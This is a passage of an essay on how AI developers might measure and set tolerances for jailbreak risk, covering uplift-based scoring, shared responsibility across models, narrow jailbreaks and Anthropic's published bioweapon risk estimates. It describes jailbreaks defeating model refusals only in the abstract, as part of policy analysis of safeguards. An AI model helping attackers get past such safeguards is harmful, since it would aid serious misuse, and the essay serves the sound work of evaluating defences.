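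If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they didn't already have, it gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The model's refusals fail in both cases, so a failure rate would count both equally.

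Measuring risk by uplift can also understate every developer's responsibility. Suppose ten models could each give an attacker the same dangerous help, which is available nowhere else. Removing any one model would make no difference, so each developer could claim that its uplift is zero, even though the attacker would fail if all ten were removed. In its policy, Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models pose similar risks.

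The number of tasks a jailbreak works on can also be a poor guide to its danger. Thezvi argues that an attacker might be stuck on just one problem that a single conversation could solve. For that attacker, a narrow jailbreak would be as useful as a universal one. A developer therefore has to estimate S(B) for particular tasks, including those that need only one answer.

### Whether to set a number at all

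A numerical tolerance can suggest more precision than anyone has. Anthropic (2026) says its Risk Reports "quantify risk" across its models, but the estimates in the August report are uncertain. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that each potential attacker would try to develop a new biological weapon much worse than COVID-19, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon or accidentally release it.

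Multiplying these gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each attacker. With ten potential attackers, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range thezvi reports. The high end is 400 times the low end. Thezvi thinks even the high end may be too low, because large states might be more likely to try if they expected to succeed, and accidental releases seem more likely to him than Anthropic assumes.

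Anthropic says one reason its policy relies on arguments is that the company can't yet specify in much detail which tests or protections will be needed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) likewise doesn't recommend an ideal combination of safeguards, because researchers are still working out how to measure how well safeguards resist new attacks.

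A developer that releases a model with a known failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has decided to tolerate that rate, even if it describes the risk only as "low". Publishing the numbers lets other people find mistakes. Thezvi could dispute each of Anthropic's three estimates because the company had published them.

A limit set early is also harder to relax under pressure. Thezvi expects that if a model crossed a company's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He accepts that companies should sometimes loosen their rules, but thinks they should require much stronger reasons when a release is waiting.

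A rough estimate of the failure rate can be useful even if it is off by a factor of ten, as long as the developer publishes the range and doesn't treat the midpoint as a fact. A developer that can't defend any estimate can assume that refusals will fail, as IEC 62304 requires for medical software, and ask what else would prevent harm. Under that assumption, the first risk budget would have 100 harmful outcomes a year, and other safeguards would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000 harmful attempts to meet the limit. A developer that can't show its safeguards are that effective could restrict the dangerous capability to vetted users, which would also reduce the number of attempts.
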